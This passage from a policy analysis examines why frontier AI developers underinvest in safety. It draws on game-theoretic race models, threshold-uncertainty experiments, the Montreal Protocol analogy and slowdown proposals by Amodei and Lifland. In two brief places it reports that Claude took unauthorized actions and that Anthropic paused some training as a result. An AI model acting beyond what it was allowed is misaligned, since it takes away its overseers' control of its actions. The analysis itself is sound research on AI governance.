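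The ozone treaty also had advantages unrelated to trade. Barrett argues that every industrial country gained so much from banning these chemicals that it would have wanted to ban them even if no others did, and therefore faced no dilemma. Poorer countries were harder to bring in, so the treaty gave them more time to comply and, after its 1990 revision, money from a Multilateral Fund. Because penalties and assistance worked together, we cannot tell from the high participation rate how much either would have achieved alone.

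### What safeguards cost an AI developer

Delay is the most visible burden for an AI company. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic later postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. It also put off some product launches and the full internal use of an advanced model, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. A company that delays may also lose its lead, depending on what its rivals do meanwhile.

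Safety work takes staff away from other projects. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. These employees could otherwise have worked on making the next model more capable.

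The cost of computing power is harder to estimate. Every test of a model uses chips that could be training another model or serving customers. Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, but the reports don't include the price of those clusters or the number of chips Anthropic uses for testing.

Disclosure also puts a company at a disadvantage, though less obviously. Embedded evaluators may see its unreleased models and research plans, and rivals and regulators can learn from a detailed safety policy how it makes difficult decisions. A company that publishes the exact result at which it will stop training also gives up some freedom to change its mind.

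These figures come from one company's account of its own conduct and do not give a total in money. Some of the work also benefits the company itself. Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and a company with valuable trade secrets would have done some of that anyway. How much a company loses from a delay is also uncertain if its staff and chips have other useful work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might just be spending the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

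The problem extends to preparations for accidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies should do together if prevention fails. These policies set conditions for testing or withholding a model, but contain little about how a company would coordinate its response with other companies, cloud providers or governments.

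Mengesha attributes this gap to concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. The costs fall on whoever must slow development, limit the use of a model or keep emergency capacity in reserve. The benefits reach many others, including companies that made no preparations. Firms also profit from speed and market share, while society gains more from being able to absorb a shock. This predictably leads to free riding and to holdouts that refuse to cooperate until they get better terms.

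Preparation also takes work long after a company adopts a policy. Someone has to work out which scenarios matter, collect data and keep the warning signs up to date. If the threshold for action is too low, false alarms damage the policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it. If it is too high, harm accumulates before anyone acts. Mengesha expects companies to prefer vague rules because they postpone these problems and leave managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

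One proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in specified emergencies and what resources they would use. Reviewers would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies with better plans might receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised.

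These are selective incentives in Olson's sense, and they resemble Montreal's trade restrictions because a company that stays out would lose something. Whether they would be large enough is unknown. Mengesha draws on experience in nuclear safety, public health and other fields, but does not measure developers' costs or test the registry, and acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out.

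### Whether safety pays for itself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) disputes the idea that safety is mainly a private cost. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces encourage others to copy it. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe version. Published safety methods can spread, good practices attract talented staff, and public analyses of risk can improve oversight.

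His main example is hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

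In the six-firm example, private gains solve the problem if they are large enough. If a safeguard brings its adopter staff and sales worth 0.8, its net cost is only 0.2, less than the 0.3 it returns to the adopter, so every firm will adopt it without an agreement. A smaller private gain may make an agreement worse. At 0.5, a firm acting alone would still lose 0.2, but an agreement would need only two members to be worthwhile. The other four could stay out, and the total gain would be 2.6, compared with 3.2 if there were no private gain.

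That calculation leaves the outsiders' payoffs unchanged, but a company that attracts better staff often takes them from a rival, which then has a reason to adopt the practice even if it has no interest in safety. Once every company has adopted it, none has a hiring advantage, but any company that dropped it would be at a disadvantage. Amodei's mechanism would therefore work much like a penalty for staying out.

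The evidence for this is thin. Amodei gives no figures on how many candidates made their choice for this reason, and in the passage he names no practice that a rival adopted as a result. He is also describing conversations with people who had chosen his company. A rival interested in a practice might adopt it, or might only change how it presents itself to recruits.

Safety policies did spread from one company to another. Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own. This is consistent with a race to the top, but some companies may have published policies because they were among the sixteen that had promised governments in Seoul they would. Companies also give up much less by writing a policy than by delaying a model, so the spread of policies is weak evidence that they will copy safeguards that require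 larger sacrifices.

A developer is more likely to profit from safety work when poor safety would harm its customers. A business that buys an AI system can refuse one that leaks its data, but it has less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that market forces generally encourage enough care over product accidents and small risks, but too little over catastrophes that harm people other than the customer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that safety research has high initial costs and that its results spread to competitors.

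Reputation is partly a public good too. Trout points out that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station would damage the whole industry. A careful developer might keep a better name than its rivals and still face angry customers and strict new laws because of a rival's accident. Until then, the careless rival would have benefited from the industry's good name.

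Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also creates a race to the bottom, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, the private rewards did not fully make up for those sacrifices, and the company accepted the loss because of its beliefs. Such conviction has limits. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

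## Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Anthropic's old pledge to pause did not specify how far capabilities would have to outstrip safety research before it applied. Such a vague limit is hard to apply, and it also changes rivals' incentives. If six developers know exactly how much precaution will prevent a disaster, any one that does less will bring the disaster on itself. But if they know only that the limit lies within a wide range, each can hope that the others have already done enough.

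### How a wide range weakens the incentive

Suppose six developers can each contribute up to 20 units of effort, such as weeks of extra testing, and each unit lowers the contributor's payoff by 1. If their combined effort falls short of some threshold, a disaster lowers every developer's payoff by 20. They know only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *W*. Within that range, one more unit of effort lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*W*, so it is worth 20/*W* to the developer that contributes it. That is more than the 1 the developer gives up only if *W* is below 20. More generally, if a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by *L*, a developer has reason to contribute only if *L*/*W* exceeds the payoff it gives up per unit.

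Whether the range is 50 to 60 or 20 to 60, the six developers are completely safe if each contributes 10 units. The table compares what happens under each range if five of them do so and the sixth contributes nothing.

| | Range 50 to 60 | Range 20 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one more unit to a developer | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disaster if the sixth drops out | 100% | 25% |
| Expected loss to the sixth | 20 | 5 |
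| Effort it saves | 10 | 10 |

With the narrow range, when the others contribute, the sixth developer would save 10 but lose 20 by holding back, so it contributes. If the others did nothing, it couldn't reach even 50 alone and would waste its effort. The narrow range therefore produces a stag hunt.

With the wide range, the sixth developer saves 10 by not contributing and expects to lose only 5 as a result, so it drops out. The others can reason the same way, until nobody contributes and each loses 20, although all of them would have preferred to contribute 10. Each additional unit contributed is worth only 0.5 to the developer that contributes it but 3 to the six together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

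The average threshold in the second case is 40 rather than 55, so disaster should be easier to avoid. Developers still hold back because any particular unit of effort will probably make no difference.

*Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) similarly concludes that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a known threshold if the benefits are high relative to the costs, but that coordination typically collapses if they don't know where the threshold is. It makes little difference whether extreme values of the threshold are very rare or fairly common.

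### What people did in the laboratory

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the collective-risk game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players start with €40 each and decide in each of ten rounds whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They keep whatever money they have left if the account reaches €120, and otherwise lose that money with a probability they know from the start. Half the groups reached the target when that probability was 90 per cent, but groups generally failed when it was 50 or 10 per cent.

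The failures at lower probabilities are easy to understand, because paying a fair share leaves a player no better off on average than if nobody pays. A player who pays a fair share of €20 ends up with €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €36 at a 10 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €4 at 90 per cent. The groups that failed at 90 per cent knew the target and the risk, and still didn't manage to coordinate.

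Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew. Four hundred students in Magdeburg, Germany, played once, in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

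When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten avoided it when the threshold stayed at 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance of avoiding it.

Players who didn't know the threshold promised more than those who did, but contributed less. On average they proposed a group target of 166 chips, compared with 152 when the threshold was known, and their personal pledges were also slightly higher. Yet their groups bought only 77 chips, compared with 151. Questionnaire answers indicate that many players used a high proposal to encourage the others to contribute, which may explain the difference. A joint statement with ambitious goals may therefore be a poor sign of what its signatories will do if they are unsure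 how much is needed.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how narrow the range must be for players to cooperate. An expensive chip had a net cost of €0.95, because a player who bought one got €0.05 of its price back. Dividing the €15 loss by €0.95 gives 15.8 chips, so theory predicted cooperation if the range was narrower than that and failure if it was wider.

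| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept or exceeded their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. The drop between widths of 10 and 20 is striking because the two games look almost the same to a player and differ only in what the theory predicts. But the figures in the first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably come from the same groups and should not count as a second confirmation.

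Groups can fail to cooperate even when they know the threshold. Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues repeated the collective-risk game with a target of €120 but changed when the reward arrived. Each player kept an extra €45 if their group met the target, and otherwise had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), seven of ten groups succeeded when players would get this money the next day, and four of ten when they had to wait seven weeks. In a third version, the money would pay for planting oak trees. None of the eleven groups succeeded, although Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* notes that one reached €116.

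With the oak trees, the benefit came decades later and also went mostly to other people, so we can't tell which change mattered more. But much of the benefit of an AI company's precautions is also delayed and goes to outsiders.

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

Barrett and Dannenberg's students played only once, whereas companies can watch one another and learn more about the danger over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore ran a ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025). Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

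Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster on average, compared with 42 per cent for groups that never learned more than the original range. A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help, and the chance was 38 per cent. After a more precise warning, of $108 to $132, contributions were clearly higher and the chance rose to 61 per cent. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 42 and 61 per cent was not statistically significant.

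Uncertainty did much less damage here than in the one-round games. Repetition may be part of the reason, but the range also started at zero, so every dollar improved the group's chances. In the one-round game with a range of 100 to 200, a group had to buy 100 chips before its chances improved.

Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed enough to be certain of avoiding disaster. A contribution of $22 from each of the six players would have guaranteed safety, but most groups aimed for about $20 each, which left roughly an even chance of disaster.

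A warning can also show parties that they need to do more than they thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 750 adults online in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Groups of five began knowing only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, they received a more or less precise warning that it was close to 150. They contributed much more afterwards, but only 28 per cent of groups given the less precise warning reached 150, and 36 per cent of those given the more precise one. Groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start did about as well, at 28 per cent.

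The groups that received the warning had little time left to act on it. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by the halfway point needed 90 more, and the rules allowed at most 100 in the remaining rounds. The cost of the higher threshold also made success less likely. Every group succeeded when it knew from the start that the threshold was 100, but only 64 per cent did when they knew it was 150, which required three-quarters of their money.

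Pledges made after the warning generally predicted people's contributions better than those made at the start. This suggests that developers should renew their commitments when they learn something new about the danger, instead of relying on a promise from two years earlier.

### From small groups of players to AI companies

Frontier developers have some advantages over these players because they are few, know who the others are, and will deal with one another again. Jacquet thought her groups would probably have cooperated more if players had not been anonymous and had been able to reward or punish each other. People who already share a resource may also behave differently from students. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) found that 256 Colombian fishers continued to cooperate on average when their game included a threshold.

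The size of the loss is harder to apply to AI. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might expect cooperation to be easy, because a large enough *L* outweighs even a very wide range. If each developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster rather than 20, a unit of effort would be worth 25 with a range of 40, far above its cost of 1.

But a company may act on a much smaller figure. It can lose no more than it is worth, however many people it harms, although a global disaster would also harm its executives. It may also doubt that a disaster would happen. If it puts the chance at 1 per cent, its expected loss falls from 1,000 to 10, and the same unit of effort is worth only 0.25. Students who were unsure whether they would lose €10 or €20 still cooperated, but they knew they would lose something. Milinski's groups mostly failed when they might well lose nothing. Doubt about whether AI could cause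 a catastrophe is therefore probably a greater obstacle than doubt about how bad it would be.

Players in the laboratory also agreed on the range, because the experimenter told them what it was. One AI company may think current precautions are sufficient while another thinks they fall far short, and neither can check which view is right. The evidence on this deeper uncertainty is mixed. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some studies in which groups did better when they knew the odds of each possible threshold, and others that found no significant difference.

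Incidents could serve as warnings to companies, but they resemble the vague warning that Hurlstone's players received more than the precise one. Anthropic, for example, suspended some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Such an incident mainly shows that something has gone wrong. It can persuade people that danger is closer, but they can't tell from it whether a delay of six weeks would be enough or whether they would need six years.

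### Each company draws its own line

The Seoul commitments let each company set its own limits on risk, so the limits can differ from company to company. Suppose developers A and B both worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A sets its limit where a model gives real help to a novice, and B sets its limit where a model lets an expert do something no expert could do before. A model could then cross A's limit while remaining well within B's.

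The two companies would also need different evidence. A could compare novices who use the model with novices who don't, while B would have to ask specialists whether a result was truly new. Neither test would show whether the other company's model had crossed that company's limit, and under both, people could still disagree about how much help is too much. If A delayed a release and B did not, B could truthfully say that it had kept its promise.

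Mengesha wants companies to disclose, in the emergency plans they share, what triggers a decision and how they make it. Each developer would then know where its rivals intended to stop, though still not where the danger begins.

The use of AI to improve AI is even harder to divide into safe and unsafe. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. At one end, AI models help write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor does the same. He thinks companies should not go that far and wants a principled way to set an earlier limit.

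He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. The length of the wait is easy to check, but somebody has to decide what counts as significantly greater. A company that improved its model in many small steps might argue that no single step qualified.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk, under a process that avoids arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power but expects disputed judgement calls to be unavoidable, given the current science of risk assessment. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He favours limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research over rules that depend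 on capability thresholds.

Because such a limit would be a number, a company would know whether it had crossed it, and a government could penalise the company for doing so, even though nobody can show that danger begins exactly there. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the same kind of substitution for climate change. They argue that if an uncertain disaster doesn't deter people, they need a penalty they impose themselves, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

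### How much slowing would be enough

Amodei and Lifland both want AI development to slow down, but they disagree about how much. Amodei writes that good choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development wasn't possible.

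Lifland thinks reducing the risk this far will take many years of slowdown. He does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI far more capable than people, even with AI speeding up the work.

He also estimates how much time particular measures would buy. The project's model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
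|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its main training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days in the model, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All the figures are highly uncertain forecasts, and nobody has yet been able to check them against an actual slowdown. The estimate for the longer waiting period also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

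Amodei and Lifland may disagree less than this suggests. Amodei doesn't say how long a slowdown should last, and Lifland infers from Amodei's few references to international coordination that he thinks slowing down within the United States could be enough. But coordination with China was one of the three steps in Amodei's earlier essay. Still, a 90-day wait could seem like a large contribution to someone who expects the necessary work to take months, and a small first step to someone who expects it to take many years.

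How much delay is needed affects what one company has reason to do. If it takes many years, a few weeks of delay don't reduce the chance of disaster unless others add a great deal more. Lifland still welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait, partly because it lets the company practise.

He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks a purely American delay could not last long enough because the United States' lead over China is far too short. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

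## Competition for the lead and shortage of time

A developer that believes safety work needs more time may still not take it, because its rivals could use that time to get ahead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

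*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. The paper is one of several attempts to model mathematically how competition affects safety. Their results range from certain disaster to voluntary restraint, depending mostly on how long the race lasts, how much the winner gains and what the rivals can see of each other.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, *µ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

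The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, since nobody uses their AI. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

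Suppose two teams have *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and gets an average payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 68 per cent. Its AI then avoids disaster only 80 per cent of the time, but its average payoff still rises to about 0.54 (0.68 × 0.8). The other team has the same reason to cut, and they undercut each other until both reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning to about 60 per cent but lower its average payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all wins now end in disaster.

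In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams and *s* cannot exceed 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the cut also adds risk whenever the team wins, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The formula gives the safety level at which the expected gain and loss from a small cut are equal.

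Two other cases in the paper let each team know its own capability, or let everyone know everyone's. With *µ* equal to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

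More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and so, usually, do more teams. But extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill contributes much more to winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

More surprisingly, teams can take fewer precautions when they know each other's capabilities. The leader then always wins, but it can take more precautions the further it is ahead of the next team. If the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.7 and enmity is 1, the leader will choose a safety level of only 0.2. At any higher level, the runner-up could win while still taking some precautions. Two teams that know they are almost level will therefore take hardly any precautions.

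This result is bleak for an industry that publishes its AI systems' test scores. But the teams in the model choose their precautions only once, so they cannot see a rival slow down and respond. The race also has a single finish line, and nothing that happens after it counts.

### How the length of the race changes behaviour

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model the race as a series of many steps. Each step brings in a little revenue, and the last brings a large prize. A developer that ignores precautions avoids their cost and moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains, and others may find out what it is doing. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others take them at first and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing well, so successful behaviour spreads.

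In one example, the prize is 10,000, each step brings in revenue of 4, and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the revenue. If it has a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step. When an unsafe developer has a 60 per cent risk of a setback, unsafe behaviour takes over in a short race, while safe and conditionally safe behaviour take over in a long one.

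The short race at that level of risk is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the small revenue from each step and counts the prize per step as 1:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| A is unsafe | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

An unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize. It gets there 1.5 times as fast and keeps the prize 40 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.6 (1.5 × 0.4). Two unsafe developers share that payoff.

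The risk of a setback decides whether this dilemma arises. When the risk is above about 78 per cent, safe behaviour spreads without regulation because recklessness is too likely to end in a setback. Below about 33 per cent, the developers do better if all of them are unsafe than if all are safe. Between these two levels, they would all do better if everyone were safe, but they end up unsafe. This middle range widens as the number of developers grows, because it becomes more likely that at least one is reckless and wins.

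Han and colleagues call the low-risk range an "innovation zone" and warn that regulation could do harm there. But they measure welfare by the racing developers' payoffs. Even when they let a setback hurt several parties, all of those parties are in the race. A risk that is acceptable by that measure may be far too high for everyone else.

A company that expects the decisive breakthrough next year has less reason to protect revenue and working relationships that would matter in ten years. Talk of an imminent breakthrough could therefore lead developers to act as they would in a short race, even if the race turns out to be long.

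### Five conditions for cooperation

The race may also have no end, with companies competing to stay ahead indefinitely, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. They also question how much a company gains by being first, since later entrants can learn from the pioneer's research and from its mistakes in the market. In other industries, these advantages have often outweighed those of being first. Their argument about a race to the bottom assumes that the leader has at least a moderate advantage.

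They identify five factors that make it more likely that companies will cooperate, by which they mean developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. In the stag hunt near the beginning, a developer needed to be more than 67 per cent confident that its rival would hold to the pledge. Changing any one of its four payoffs by a single point lowers that requirement to 50 per cent:

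| Factor | What it means | Change in payoff | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | None | 67% |
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | 4 to 5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains less | 3 to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both failing to cooperate is worse | 2 to 1 | 50% |

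Two developers who are each 60 per cent confident that the other will keep the pledge would drop it under the original payoffs but keep it after any one of these changes. Each change lowers the confidence a developer needs, while trust raises the confidence it has. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, neither a single change of one point nor complete trust would be enough to make a developer keep the pledge.

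Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker, which reduces the advantage of cutting corners. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't easily judge a model's safety.

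Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small cut in safety may be enough to take the lead. OpenAI's charter offers an unusual remedy, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI does. Someone would still have to decide whether the rival was close enough and safety-conscious enough to qualify.

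Very rapid progress could also remove the incentive to cooperate that comes from dealing with the same rivals repeatedly. If one release might settle the race, a developer that loses it may never get the chance to retaliate.

### When danger restrains the race

Competing firms can restrain themselves if the race is dangerous enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances steadily. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but if the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

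Whether the firms race depends on how great the danger is. When it is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. A firm's own recklessness can destroy its profits, just as a competitor's can, and beyond a certain level of danger the extra market share isn't worth that risk.

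The trade-off between profit and safety is simplest when the risk of disaster is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race, and by 10 per cent if they pace themselves, going only as fast as safety knowledge allows. The firms do better by pacing together if racing brings a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent. Even then, they may race, because one firm may still gain by breaking the arrangement. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

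In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. They may still go further than a single firm without competitors would. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

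Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, whereas openness generally helps in these models. The results differ because of what the firms learn and whether they can respond. A leader has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but reason to stop if it sees that the rival has stopped. Companies might therefore avoid some of the harm if they could verify a slowdown without revealing exactly how capable their AI systems are.

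The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know how dangerous the race is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that thinks it is low may keep racing even if it is high.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds much less restraint. Its model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

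That rule would be very strict. The racing companies use half their computing power to make models more capable, and because computing power doubles every six months, cutting that share to a quarter delays the end by only about four months. By the same formula, they would have to cut the share to less than 0.1 per cent to take 69 months.

If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in this model, because it audits safety but leaves each company free to choose its speed. If every company published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

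These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure how hard real companies are racing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. He also tried a lower risk of 25 per cent. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65 or 44 per cent of the extra danger from racing, depending on which risk he assumes, and the rest comes from each company ignoring the harm to others. Rivalry between states may work similarly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage.

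*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people behave in a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more straight away, but increased a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

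The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. People were about as likely to choose the unsafe move when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Further analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because being behind made a statistically significant difference only when the analysis included each player's first move (*p* = 0.048 with it, 0.113 without).

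Copying an opponent's recklessness is consistent with a race to the bottom, but it also means that a player who is careful can encourage the opponent to be careful. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do if their recklessness could also destroy their opponent.

### Three kinds of time pressure

Competition leaves developers short of time in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. A short delay can make a company lose its lead, companies can release new models before negotiations finish, and a fixed launch date can leave too little time for safety tests.

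How far a short delay sets a developer back depends partly on how close its competitors are. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead and found that developers held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. A leader that spent eight extra weeks on testing would often lose first place, and even Anthropic's six-week postponement of its main training run lasted most of a typical period in the lead.

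But frequent changes of lead also suggest that a company can recover from losing first place. A company that expects to regain the lead within a few months may lose some sales and publicity by delaying, but not the race. Delay is more dangerous if a lead tends to grow, which could happen once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Amodei thinks this has begun. He wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. If he is right, the leader's next model could arrive sooner because its current one is better, and a company that falls eight weeks behind could then fall further behind.

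Only a delay that rivals share removes the competitive pressure. If they all wait eight weeks, none has to lose its place, though a rival outside the agreement can still gain on them. A developer that is far enough ahead can also wait alone without losing the lead.

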